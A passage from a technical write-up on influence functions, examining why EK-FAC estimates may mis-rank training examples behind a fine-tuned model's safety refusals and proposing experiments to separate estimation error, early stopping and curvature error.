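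The experiment is to lower the weight of the top-ranked examples gradually, say to 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, while keeping every batch and random choice fixed. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the same run, which gives the predicted slope. If the prediction holds at 0.99 and 0.9 but fails at 0, the error comes from the size of the change. If the exact slope is accurate all the way to 0, the error comes from how EK-FAC influence functions estimate it. The sweep over weights in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* is similar, but it measured abstention recall and had no exact slope for comparison.

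### A PBRF that differs from the rerun

Even a perfect influence estimate describes a local change to the finished model, and the PBRF may differ from the result of rerunning training. Luo and colleagues trained for one epoch and did not report a gradient norm. For safety refusal, they deliberately used an early stage of fine-tuning because the average safety score was still improving then.

In the one-weight example, stopping early distorted the size of the estimate but not its sign. With two weights the sign can change too. Suppose the removed examples' gradient is 1 along a direction of curvature 10 and 0.01 along a direction of curvature 0.01, and f is the movement along the flat direction minus the movement along the steep one. The undamped influence function predicts a change of

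0.01 × 100 − 1 × 0.1 = +0.9

If training lasts only until τ = 0.5, formula (17) gives much less movement in the flat direction:

0.01 × 0.499 − 1 × 0.099 = −0.094

Damping of 1.54 would bring the influence estimate to −0.08, close to the right answer. Poorly chosen damping can therefore reverse a prediction when training stops early.

To isolate this explanation, researchers could start from the finished model, minimise the PBRF objective (12) for the same 1,600 deleted examples, and compare f at that solution with its average over several reruns. Neither value uses a linear estimate or EK-FAC, so a difference larger than the remaining noise must come from the mismatch between the two questions. Repeating the comparison after two, four and eight epochs would show whether the gap shrinks as training approaches convergence. OLMo2-1B is probably small enough for this, although finding the minimum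 accurately would take care.

### Errors in the curvature

The shortcuts in EK-FAC could also put the wrong examples at the top of the ranking.

Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B, where MAGIC succeeded and EK-FAC failed, narrows the possible explanations for similar failures. The test compared both methods against the same retrained models, so neither noise nor the size of the removal can explain EK-FAC's failure there. The remaining possible causes are errors in the curvature and the difference between the PBRF and a rerun.

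An experiment can separate those two by changing only how it inverts the curvature. The checkpoint, f, the training gradients and the damping all stay the same, but an iterative solver replaces EK-FAC and works with the full Gauss-Newton matrix until the answer stops changing. Comparing both estimates with the PBRF at a very small change in weight shows which is more accurate, without retraining. Researchers could then delete the examples that the better estimate ranks highest and average the results over several reruns. If this lowered refusal more than deleting the examples EK-FAC ranked highest, curvature error was part of the problem. If it still did no better than random deletion, a better approximation of the curvature would not have fixed the ranking.
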